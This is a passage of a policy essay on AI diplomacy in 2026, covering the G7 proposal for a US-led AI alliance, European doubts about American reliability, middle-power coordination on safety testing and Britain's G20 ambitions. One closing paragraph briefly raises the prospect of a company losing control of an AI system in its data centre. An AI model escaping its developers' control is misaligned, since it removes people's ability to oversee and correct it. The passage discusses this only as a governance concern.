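Allies were still willing to follow an American lead on AI when someone proposed it. At a G7 lunch in June, with Trump present, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) reports that Canada agreed but that the meeting produced nothing binding. Later that month the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that it joined after French opposition and despite growing doubts about whether Europeans could trust the United States.

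These doubts had much broader causes than talk about AI. A few posts about AI were a small grievance compared with tariffs and the threat to Greenland. Von der Leyen said in April 2025 that "the West as we knew it no longer exists", and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that the international order had suffered "a rupture, not a transition". The University of Bath's *The UK and Canada* connects such remarks to economic coercion and great-power rivalry. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) recalled Europe standing up for Greenland, which Trump had wanted to take over. She also proposed making Canada an "associate member" of the EU, according to the Commission's summary of the speech.

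No allied government is known to have called the American statements a bluff. Europeans seem to have usually interpreted them as commercial pressure. The Commission treated American objections to its rules as part of a trade dispute, and RUSI understood Vance to be offering the United States as the "partner of choice" for countries that wanted to develop AI quickly. Canada's answer at the G7 suggests that at least one government also thought American policy might change. Officials may have privately believed something else, but a European minister who thought Trump secretly feared AI would have had strong reason to press him for joint rules.

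Whether dismissing catastrophic risk has reduced the United States' influence depends on how far the middle powers manage to cooperate. They can compare test results, warn each other about incidents and agree on what evidence of safety to demand before a model goes on sale. Together they have a large market, so companies might comply. In August, Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) urged Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to pursue "coalitions of the willing", including when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) described growing interest in cooperation among the other middle powers.

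Such a coalition couldn't stop an American or Chinese company from losing control of a system in its own data centre. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, wants Britain to use the G20 to seek global guardrails against loss of control, but says this needs American and Chinese support. The United States used its own G20 presidency to argue against new bodies to oversee AI, so British officials will have to persuade the US government or settle for rules that don't bind the country leading AI development.
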